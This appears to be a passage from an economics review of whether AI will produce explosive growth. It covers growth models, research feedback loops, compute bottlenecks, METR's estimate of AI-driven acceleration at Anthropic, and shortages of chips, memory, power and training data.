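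The strength of the flywheel is a separate matter. Jones and Tonetti summarise it in a number, Φ, which is roughly

Φ ≈ (human improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / GDP growth

In the third case, growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at Φn/(1 − Φ) if Φ is below 1, where n is population growth. Φ is 0.95 based on historical patterns and 2.06 based on the computer numbers. With population growing at 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 implies that growth will eventually reach 19% a year, although getting there takes far longer than a century.

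The 19% long-run growth rate is extremely sensitive to Φ. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9%. Halving ChatGPT's automation rate would lower Φ to about 0.57 and growth to 1.3%. In the January draft, Φ was above 1, so even the historical pattern led to a growth explosion. The model is a poor guide to the twenty-second century, but its forecast of slow change over the next few decades hardly depends on whether Φ is above or below 1.

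### Could AI change the pattern?

The slow forecast assumes that automation will continue much as before, so its critics mostly argue that AI is a different kind of technology. Coey made several suggestions in March 2026 in response to the January draft. The version published later that month included the simulation based on computers, which partly addresses the complaint that the paper ignored a break with the past.

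Jones and Tonetti's figures can be used to test Coey's argument that inventors will target the bottlenecks. In 1950, an average human task and an average machine task took similar shares of income. By 2023, people did 19% of tasks and received 58% of income, so an average human task cost about six times as much as an average machine task. The reward for automating human work had grown greatly, yet the rate of automation stayed near 2% a year and slowed slightly after 2000. Inventors seem to have had plenty of incentive but lacked the means. Coey's argument therefore depends on AI making the hard tasks easier to automate, which it may well do.

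Coey also proposes adding digital workers to the model, a form of labour that companies can buy and accumulate. This changes the model less than it seems to, because Jones and Tonetti already allow machines to replace people completely in any task that machines can do, and firms can already buy more machines. More digital accountants would not relieve a shortage of electricians. Digital workers would raise growth substantially if they could do tasks that only people can do in the model, so this criticism also depends on how fast automation spreads.

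AI could also change the model's parameters. Coey thinks that AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise φ, and choose better experiments, which would raise λ. The model is sensitive to both, since Φ is proportional to λ/(1 − φ). Raising φ from −2 to −1.8 would lift Φ from 0.95 to 1.02 and turn steady growth into an eventual explosion. But this change would have little effect over the next twenty years. Φ was already above 1 in the January draft, and output in 2040 was still only 4% higher. AI would have to change the research process a great deal to bring rapid growth forward by decades.

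Coey's remaining objection is that the model lumps all ideas together, so it cannot show AI speeding up AI research in particular. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models fields of research separately. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other fields makes growth infinite within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if automation advances fast enough, but Jones and Tonetti's historical evidence casts doubt on whether it will.

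### Robots and the last human jobs

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, most directly challenges the assumption that automation will continue at its historical pace. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will still be doing some tasks for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. McCluskey expects AI to exceed human productivity by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. He thinks general-purpose robots will arrive around then, and he predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He also says Jones's model should produce a similar forecast if given his assumptions.

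This is possible to check roughly. Suppose that machines take over every task in 2030. Output then depends only on capital and how productive it is, so

output growth = machine improvement + investment share × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, and that it starts with capital worth 2.5 years of output. If machines improve by 10% a year, as in computer manufacturing, growth starts at 13%. Output per unit of capital also rises by 10% a year, which lets the economy build machines faster, and growth reaches 30% in about 2041. If machines improve by 4.1% a year, as in private business, growth starts at 7% and reaches 30% in about 2063.

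So McCluskey is about right if, as he assumes, robots replace human labour by 2030 and machines in general then improve much faster than they have in the past. The calculation favours his forecast by replacing everyone at once. Factories would need years to build enough robots to do the work of billions of people, even if a good enough design existed in 2030. But the calculation also disfavours his forecast by leaving out the additional research that the extra output could fund.

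The evidence for robots by 2030 is suggestive at best. McCluskey points to the rapid increase in the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR, and argues that physical tasks will follow. METR mainly measures software work, so extending the trend to physical tasks is a guess. He also cites ALOHA Unleashed and π0, two research projects in which learned software gives robots considerable dexterity, and says that the remaining problems are ordinary hardware engineering. Third Way's *Are Robots the New Chatbots*, a memo from a US think tank, describes a current wave of robots, some of them meant for household chores. It attributes this wave to advances in research, software and chips, including models that combine vision with language.

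Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in 2005. More than twenty years later, people still do most of the driving, even though it is a single physical task with clear rules and has attracted a great deal of investment. McCluskey would answer that for much of that time engineers were building single-purpose systems, and that learning that transfers between tasks began only about a decade ago. He also notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from such learning.

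He is right that a record ending in 2023 cannot rule out a break that began afterwards. But the record doesn't support a date of 2030 either, and a robot that can fold laundry in a laboratory is still a long way from one that can rewire an old house. Progress in robotics is the most important uncertainty in this part of the debate. If robots remain poor at physical work, the supply of human labour will still limit output for decades, however good AI becomes at everything else. If they become good and cheap, human labour will no longer be the main bottleneck, and McCluskey expects energy to become the main one instead.

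### Which work does growth need?

McCluskey accepts that machines may never take over some tasks, perhaps including professional sport, but says this won't matter because growth does not depend on them. It would matter in Jones and Tonetti's formula, where every task is essential. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) offers a way to distinguish work that growth depends on from work that it doesn't.

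Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless that work also grows or becomes infinitely valuable. He suggests producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, delivering goods and advancing science as examples. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. His suggested examples include literature, hospitality, design and the work of academic economists. These are only illustrations, and he says which work is a bottleneck will depend on what people in the future want.

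He then assumes that we achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of human work with some finite amount of compute, or computing power. He also assumes that compute keeps growing without limit. Under these assumptions, machines eventually do all bottleneck work. If a bottleneck were still left to people alone, its value would rise without limit as the rest of the economy grew, until automating it was worth the cost, however much compute it took. People may keep some supplementary work, and may work alongside machines in the rest.

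Once automation reaches the remaining tasks, an extra worker is worth only the compute they save. The contributions of compute and labour to output simply add together, whereas before, each made the other more productive. Output then grows at the same rate as compute, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. According to Restrepo, average wages still end up higher than before AGI, but they stop rising with the economy.

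The result counters the view that a few hard jobs must hold back growth forever. It does not establish how long the transition takes, and the final growth rate is an assumption, because Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. If compute grew at 3% a year, the economy would also grow at 3%, while compute growth of 30% would mean explosive economic growth. His finding that AGI in science does not lead to infinite growth in finite time also depends on compute following a fixed path that doesn't depend on the economy. If a richer economy builds more chips and power stations, some of the feedback in Jones and Tonetti's model returns.

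Restrepo's treatment of physical work is also thin. He assumes that computers can control whatever machinery a task requires, and he counts energy as part of "compute" where necessary. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, objects that physical work may need vastly more compute than mental work, and that some of it may be impossible to automate. In his numerical example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as an hour of mental work. With compute growing by 22% a year, machines can do all the mental work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92.

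Those dates deserve little weight. Bara's introduction puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10²² operations per second, but the example uses that number as the total for a whole year. Correcting this would cut the 92 years to about six. The example also assumes a workforce of half a million people. With both the corrected capacity and three billion workers, the wait for physical automation would be about 50 years. The gap between mental and physical work is a reasonable worry, but the example doesn't establish how long it would last.

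His more general result holds despite these problems. If some essential physical task can never be automated, workers permanently keep a positive share of income. How much such a task slows growth depends on the elasticity of substitution. Bara sets it at 1, so if physical and mental work are equally important, output growth is half the growth rate of compute plus half that of physical work. If compute grew by 22% a year, output would grow by about 10%, even if the physical bottleneck were permanent. With an elasticity below 1, as Jones and Tonetti assume, the same bottleneck would eventually slow growth to the rate at which people improve.

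## Whether automated research runs short of people, computing or time

Research has a special place in the debate about bottlenecks because AI that did research could find ways around the other constraints. It could design robots good enough to take over the remaining physical work, or invent cheaper power stations and quicker ways to test drugs. AI that only did accounting would make accounting cheap without easing any other constraint. But research is itself a kind of production that needs researchers, computers, laboratories and time, and a shortage of any of these could hold it back.

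### The idea production function

In 1990 the economist Paul Romer proposed that ideas grow at a rate equal to the number of researchers multiplied by their efficiency. If efficiency stays the same, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from the US think tank EIG, notes that the share of inventors in the US workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, yet productivity growth was weak.

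Jones and Tonetti's flywheel allows for this through a formula that Jones first proposed in 1995. New ideas per year equal q × R^λ × Q^φ, where R is research effort and Q is the stock of ideas.

If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work, so twice as many of them find less than twice as many ideas. If φ is below 1, each percentage gain takes more effort than the last. Dividing both sides by Q turns the left side into a growth rate, which stays constant only if research effort keeps growing:

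growth of ideas = λ/(1 − φ) × growth of research effort

The fraction λ/(1 − φ) is the return to research, or how many times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort.

The best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find concerns Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. According to EIG, Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues found that maintaining this pace takes 18 times as much research as in 1971. Research effort therefore doubled about four times while transistor counts doubled more than twenty times, a return of about five doublings in transistor counts per doubling of research. For the whole US economy, the values that Jones and Tonetti use (λ = 1 and φ = −2) give a return of one third.

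Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of technology also doubles the amount of research that AI can do. With a return of five, the extra research is more than enough to keep technology improving at the same rate, so progress accelerates, whereas with a return of one third it is too little and progress slows. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so a sceptic has to show that they get harder to find faster than AI adds research effort.

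Some economists doubt that ideas are getting harder to find. Teresa Fort and four colleagues, whose work EIG describes, studied more than four decades of data on US firms. They found that firms now get, if anything, more ideas per dollar of research, and turn ideas into growth about as well as before. They attribute the slowdown in growth to trends common to all firms. This may conflict less than it seems to with the finding by Bloom's team that ideas are getting harder to find. Bloom's team measured results such as transistors per chip, while Fort's data include patents, and a patent may represent less progress than it once did. But if Fort's team is right, a shortage of ideas isn't holding growth back, so AI scientists would not address the cause of the slowdown.

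### When AI research could sustain its own acceleration

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the idea production function to AI itself. Their stock of ideas is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a new method halves the computing power needed to train an equally capable model. They ask whether progress could keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and computers stayed the same.

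Suppose efficiency rises by 1%. If the amount of new progress each year also rises by 1%, the growth rate doesn't change. Growth accelerates only if yearly progress rises by more than 1%, and two feedback loops determine whether it does. In the first, existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find, and the strength of this loop is φ. In the second, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research. If 1% more efficiency adds c% to capability, and 1% more capability adds e% to yearly progress, the strength of this second loop is c × e. Progress accelerates by itself if the loops sum to more than one:

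φ + c × e > 1

Capability affects progress by adding to research effort. If 1% more capability adds u% to effort, then e = λ × u, and the condition becomes

return to research × u × c > 1

Most arguments about bottlenecks in AI research concern u, the extent to which more capable AI increases total research effort. If people, computing or time run short, u is small and the product falls below one.

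Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Staff and computing for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. To sustain the acceleration, a seven-point gain must therefore roughly triple research effort, which is an increase of 15% per point. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

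The paper roughly estimates that each point has actually raised productivity by 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. The paper therefore concludes that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, although the gain per point is probably rising.

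This conclusion could easily change. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would give only 4% per point. But the 9% is an average over 16 points, and if the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine, the gain per point would have met the threshold. The threshold is just as uncertain. One estimate they list puts the efficiency improvement at tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research inputs, that would cut the threshold to about 7%, below the 9%. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models grew a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are growing that much faster than they used to, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

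*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses different data and also finds the evidence closely balanced. In its model, AI has to become able to do more research tasks and get more work out of each unit of computing. With efficiency gains alone, the tasks that still need humans limit progress, while capability gains alone spread a fixed number of computers over more tasks. Capability seems to be improving fast enough, since the length of tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every four months since 2023. The return on efficiency is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations, though the paper warns that this is not a probability.

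An acceleration could also start and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level software that uses 50% of a chip's potential. AI may improve it quickly, but by at most a factor of two. If training a model requires two processes and AI makes only one of them cheaper, the other soon accounts for nearly all the cost.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of compute. If a laboratory gained a million AI researchers but no extra computers, they might spend most of their time waiting for results. Whether this would stop an acceleration depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which is what σ means here.

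Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for explosive progress when compute is fixed. If σ is above 1, the condition is φ + λ > 1, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, compute caps research effort, and progress explodes only if φ is above 1. They find that implausible, because human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

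Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, and wages fell as a share of spending, as they should if compute can easily replace labour. The resulting estimate is σ = 2.58. But the largest models also grew, so an experiment close to the size of a leading model became more expensive, even relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu count these near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate is σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

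The data are too weak to settle which version is right. The authors had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption holds constant the number of near-frontier experiments, the input whose effect they want to measure. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which helps explain why that equation fits so well. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

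Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) addresses the version of the argument that takes its value of σ from the rest of the economy. Epoch AI had cited an estimate of about 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. The earlier CES formula shows what that value would imply for AI research if labour and compute start out equally important and compute stays fixed.

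| σ | AI progress with 100 times the research labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times as fast | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 3.9 times | 4.9 times | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 6.0 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 7.7 times | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 32 times | no limit |

Forethought argues that σ in AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1. It finds it implausible that progress would hit a ceiling below ten times today's speed, because a huge number of excellent researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, run smaller ones and optimise every piece of software. The economic estimates of σ also come from adding more workers of the same kind, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster too. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was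 that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee. Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, because firms learn to use whatever they have plenty of, and fast-thinking AI might reorganise in this way within weeks.

On this view, a shortage of compute limits progress only at a late stage. Forethought sees little difference between σ = 0.83 and σ = 1 until research labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. This slightly understates the difference, which is already threefold in the table at a thousand times the labour. Still, tenfold faster progress would be a dramatic change even if progress never sped up further. Forethought puts the chance of a very large software explosion at 10% to 40%. In such an explosion, better algorithms alone would achieve as much within a year as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

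The history of AI research also counts against the low values of σ. Between 2012 and 2025, the compute available for AI experiments grew by a factor of about 100 million, while the number of people doing frontier research grew by a factor of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000. If the two inputs matter equally today and σ is 0.71, compute must have been so scarce in 2012 that 1% more researchers would have sped up progress by less than 0.03%, which is hard to believe. The formula also implies that companies should spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips get cheaper, but that share has grown.

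Defenders of the compute bottleneck can reply by counting only near-frontier experiments. The number a company can run has stayed flat or fallen slightly, because models grew as fast as the supply of chips. After allowing for duplicated work, research labour may have grown only about tenfold relative to these experiments, which is easily consistent with a σ of 0.71. Forethought answers that if near-frontier experiments were the constraint, algorithmic progress would have slowed over the past ten years. This is a good argument against a σ near zero, and so against Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. It is weaker against 0.71, since a growing number of researchers could have made up for slightly fewer experiments.

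One thought experiment avoids the question of how to count experiments. It compares OpenAI with an imaginary company that has the same computers, but whose researchers think ten times more slowly and whose best scientist is only as good as OpenAI's median employee. If that company would make much slower progress, then faster and better researchers would probably speed up OpenAI too, because it would be an odd coincidence if the benefits ran out at exactly OpenAI's current level.

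Compute might also limit the gains from better algorithms. Some research suggests that past improvements paid off mainly in very large models. In the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, better algorithms stop helping once they get ahead of the compute available for training, so even perfect researchers would have to wait for more chips. Overall, a compute shortage looks more likely to cap a software explosion at some multiple of today's speed than to prevent one, but nobody has a good estimate of that multiple.

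### Work that still needs people

Automated research could also run short of human labour if AI can do only part of the job. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), many researchers thought AI lacked creativity or research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Two of them described the problem as validation, saying that AI can easily produce many ideas but that it is harder to tell the good ones from the bad. One participant called human time a "massive binding constraint" that would disappear once models passed a certain threshold.

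A researcher with good taste in experiments needs to run fewer of them, and so uses less compute. If AI develops good taste, extra research labour can replace more of the compute. There are signs that AI is developing it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic compared its models' decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 did better in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos Preview did better in 64% in April 2026. Models also outperform people on optimisation problems that take a person 8 to 40 hours, but they still often fail at complex debugging.

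OpenAI has published figures on how often its agents finish research work unaided, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| OpenAI's estimate of tasks its agents complete without human help | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
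| Tasks that take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates vary widely by type of work. OpenAI estimates 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The company says people are still central to AI development, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

The tasks that agents can't do can limit how much they speed up research. Suppose every research task is necessary, agents do 46% of the work instantly, and people move to the other 54%. Research then goes at most 1/0.54, or about 1.9, times as fast. If agents do 79% of the work, the limit is nearly five times, and at 95% it is twenty times. Steady progress in automation would therefore bring modest gains for years and then very large ones. This calculation overstates the speedup because it leaves out the time people need to choose the tasks and check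 the results.

The amount of code that researchers write is a poor guide to how much automation has sped up research. Anthropic reported that the lines of code its engineers merge per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Kwa, a researcher who has analysed this figure, points out that if other work were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could raise code output only to a limited extent. Engineers who used to spend half their time on other work, for example, could at most double their output. The eightfold rise therefore means that they now write more code for each unit of other work. They may be testing many more ideas in code but finding good ones about as often as before, in which case the value of their research has risen much less than eightfold.

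### Experiments that take time

Some processes take a fixed amount of time, however many researchers work on them. In the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), Shulman, a researcher, dismissed most proposed bottlenecks but named time as "one exception". A pregnancy takes about nine months, a crystal may need a certain number of days to grow, and a study of how the human brain develops over 80 years takes 80 years. Time is probably the hardest constraint to remove with money or intelligence.

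Shulman's own example suggests that a slow step matters only when growth is fast relative to it. Human reproduction limits population growth to about 4% a year. That limit made no difference when technology took a thousand years to double, because population could keep up. It became a constraint only once technology doubled every 20 years or so. By the same reasoning, an economy that grows at 30% a year doubles in 2.6 years, so a step that takes weeks would not hold it back, but an essential step that takes ten years could.

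Shulman also said he had found no good candidate for a process that would stop fast growth. Chemists and materials scientists can run many experiments in parallel and around the clock, and simulations can replace some of them, as AlphaFold did by predicting the shapes of proteins. Scientists can also study people who are already old instead of waiting for newborns to age. This is persuasive for industrial technology but less so for medicine, where testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years, even before regulatory review.

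Delays within AI research also matter. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting gain in research productivity. Developers have to train, test and deploy a new model before it can help build the next one. If each round took at least six months and doubled AI's research ability, that ability could grow at most fourfold a year. In models without a delay, the rounds keep getting shorter until progress becomes infinite. A minimum delay rules that out, though fourfold annual growth would still be extraordinarily fast.

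### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence on all three shortages comes from METR, which sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 to interview about fifteen employees and study internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own version of the Epoch index. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

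Other analyses of the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. The estimate also applies mainly to well-specified tasks. Even so, it is much better evidence than a survey asking engineers how productive they feel. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic in May for relying on such a survey, partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

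If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, it has made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. That exceeds the ceiling of 1.3 in the table for σ = 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. The comparison is rough, because the table holds research compute fixed and Anthropic may have been adding more of it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident only that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Still, anyone who applies the economy-wide value to AI research now has to account for this evidence.

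Lorica also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes a similar view but allows that bottlenecks might still appear.

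The weak part of this extrapolation is the step from faster progress to compounding progress. Cunningham and colleagues' condition describes what would happen if the number of people and computers stayed constant, but AI companies have been adding both very quickly. A company can double its pace with the help of AI and still slow down if the supply of chips stops growing. METR's evidence does show that none of the proposed shortages had stopped AI research from speeding up by late 2026.

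### Faster AI research and faster science

AI research is unusually easy to automate because its experiments run on computers, often finish within hours or days, and produce results that a benchmark can score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The feedback loop needs only the narrow kind, so AI could rapidly get better at optimising software and solving mathematical problems while improving slowly at work that has little data or no clear test of success. Narrow progress could also spill over into other work if, for instance, an AI working on benchmarks discovered a way to learn new skills from very few examples, which would help with almost everything.

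*From AGI to ASI* (2026) is more optimistic about research in general. It argues that once artificial researchers are as good as human ones, a field can expand by adding computers, which is much faster and cheaper than training scientists for years. This could outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas in every field. The argument works well for mathematics, but less well for biology, where research also requires cells, instruments and patients.

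If AI sped up only the desk work in such fields, untested hypotheses would pile up, as the weak-link model predicts when only one stage of research speeds up. If AI let a laboratory scientist do a 40-hour week's work in 33 hours, research would speed up by about 21%, and by less if the experiments took as long as before. To get through the backlog, laboratories would need more equipment and either more technicians or robots that can do their work. Automating even a little of the laboratory work could have a large effect, as it does in Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' simulation.

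## Chips, electricity and data

AI that writes software, keeps accounts or controls robots runs on chips in data centres that use a great deal of electricity, and developers need data to train the models. Several of these inputs were scarce in 2026. Whether that scarcity limits economic growth depends on how fast suppliers can add more and what buyers can use instead.

### Chip plants and packaging

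Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the advanced chips that AI runs on, using designs from Nvidia and other companies. Its newest processes, 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre, were still short of capacity in September 2026, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in June that the company was "trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In October he could not say whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

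A shortage like this would normally push prices up sharply, but TSMC has avoided steep increases. In July, on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei joked that he would like to charge four or five times as much, then said customers could not survive such an increase. TSMC instead rations its capacity, so the shortage leads to longer waits more than to higher prices.

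After TSMC prints a chip, advanced packaging joins the processor and its memory into one unit. Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and he welcomed Intel's rival method, EMIB. Wang (2026) reports in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that outside packaging firms are expanding too.

Buyers can switch away from Nvidia more easily than from TSMC. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, TPU shipments reached about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, and their total computing power was twice that of the previous quarter's shipments. Amazon has also been getting more 3-nanometre manufacturing capacity for its chips. But both companies depend on TSMC, so they compete with Nvidia for capacity at the same scarce plants.

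Despite all this, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. A shortage in this industry means that demand has grown even faster than supply.

### Memory

The price signal is much clearer for memory. DRAM is the memory that holds data while a computer works on it, and AI chips use stacks of it right beside the processor. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports the research firm Counterpoint's estimate that DRAM revenue rose 369% in a year, to nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4%. Average prices must therefore have risen about 4.5-fold. Some of that rise probably reflects a shift towards more expensive kinds of memory, but the extra spending still produced very little extra output.

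Memory is also taking a growing share of data-centre builders' budgets. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that capital spending by the big cloud companies will rise by 98% in 2026 and by another 50% in 2027, with memory's share rising from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. If so, their spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, will fall by about 9% in 2027. This fits the weak-link formula, in which an essential input's cost share rises as it becomes scarcer relative to everything else. Memory's rising share also means that the growth in total spending overstates the growth in computing.

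Other buyers are cutting back. Makers of consumer electronics are struggling to absorb higher memory prices, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). US Federal Reserve economists found that AI-related price rises, including those for software, were large enough to raise headline inflation (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026).

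The shortage may be starting to ease. TrendForce expects quarterly price rises for ordinary DRAM to shrink from 10–15% at the end of 2026 to 0–5% in the second half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Prices would still be 8% to 31% higher at the end of 2027 than at the start. But industry sources in Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026) expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. That is hard to reconcile with slowing price rises, unless many buyers have already given up.

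### Data centres and power

Data center buildings go up fairly quickly. The AI company xAI built its Colossus supercomputer in 122 days, though one to two years is more typical, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Sites that need more than a gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, usually take one to three years. Some take longer, such as Meta's Hyperion, which will need four or five.

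Electricity is cheap compared with the chips that use it. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* (2024) compares the two costs for Nvidia's H100 chip, which cost about $30,000 and needs 1.7 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. A gas power station costs about $900 per kilowatt to build, or $2,500 if it also captures its carbon emissions. Paying for the power station and its fuel would therefore add at most about 20% to the cost of the chips. Epoch AI expected this to reach 40% by 2030, because chips were getting cheaper faster than they were getting more energy-efficient.

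AI companies can therefore afford to outbid almost anyone for power. Getting it delivered takes longer.

| What a company needs | Time to get it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Another plant using an existing chip process | 15 to 20 months from announcement, in one recent case | 张 |
| A new chip process, from development to mass production | five to seven years | TSMC |
| A typical AI supercomputer site | one to two years | Epoch AI |
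| A gas or solar power station | under two years | Epoch AI |
| An electrical transformer | up to two years | Epoch AI |
| Connection of a new power station to the US grid | five years on average | Epoch AI |
| A long-distance transmission line | about ten years | Epoch AI |

For electricity, the slowest steps are connecting to the grid and building transmission lines, so companies try to avoid the grid. Some buy power from a plant next door. Amazon contracted for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear station beside its Pennsylvania site, although two utilities objected that the deal avoided shared grid costs. Companies can also spread their electricity use across sites. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimates that AI's electricity use splits roughly equally between training, experiments and running finished models. Running models doesn't require a single huge site, so companies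 can do it wherever power is available.

In January 2026, a large cloud company told Wei that it had started work on its power supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was now the bottleneck, according to *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Wei had also looked into turbines, racks and cooling, and found them "so far, so good". A customer that wants more chips has good reason to tell its supplier that nothing else is in short supply, but TSMC also checks data centres' progress directly because it doesn't want its chips to end up in storage.

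### Training data

Data has no market price as memory does, so a shortage is harder to see. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the public web contained about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text (a token is a word or part of one), roughly 30 times as much as the largest known training set. Developers usually get the best results by increasing a model's size and its data together. Using all of that text would mean training a model 30 times as large on 30 times as much data, which takes 900 times as much computing. The computing used in training runs was growing fourfold a year, so developers would reach this "data wall" in about five years, around 2029.

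Images, audio and video might triple the supply of training data. Developers can also have models generate their own training data (synthetic data). This works best where a computer can check the result, as with a mathematical proof or a piece of code. Running out of text might therefore slow AI progress in jobs like nursing more than in mathematics and programming.

### How shortages ease

A shortage of an input usually sets off changes that reduce it. The price rises, and the buyers who value the input least drop out, as some phone and computer makers are doing with memory. High profits then give suppliers the money and the motive to build more capacity, and the remaining buyers look for ways to use less of the input.

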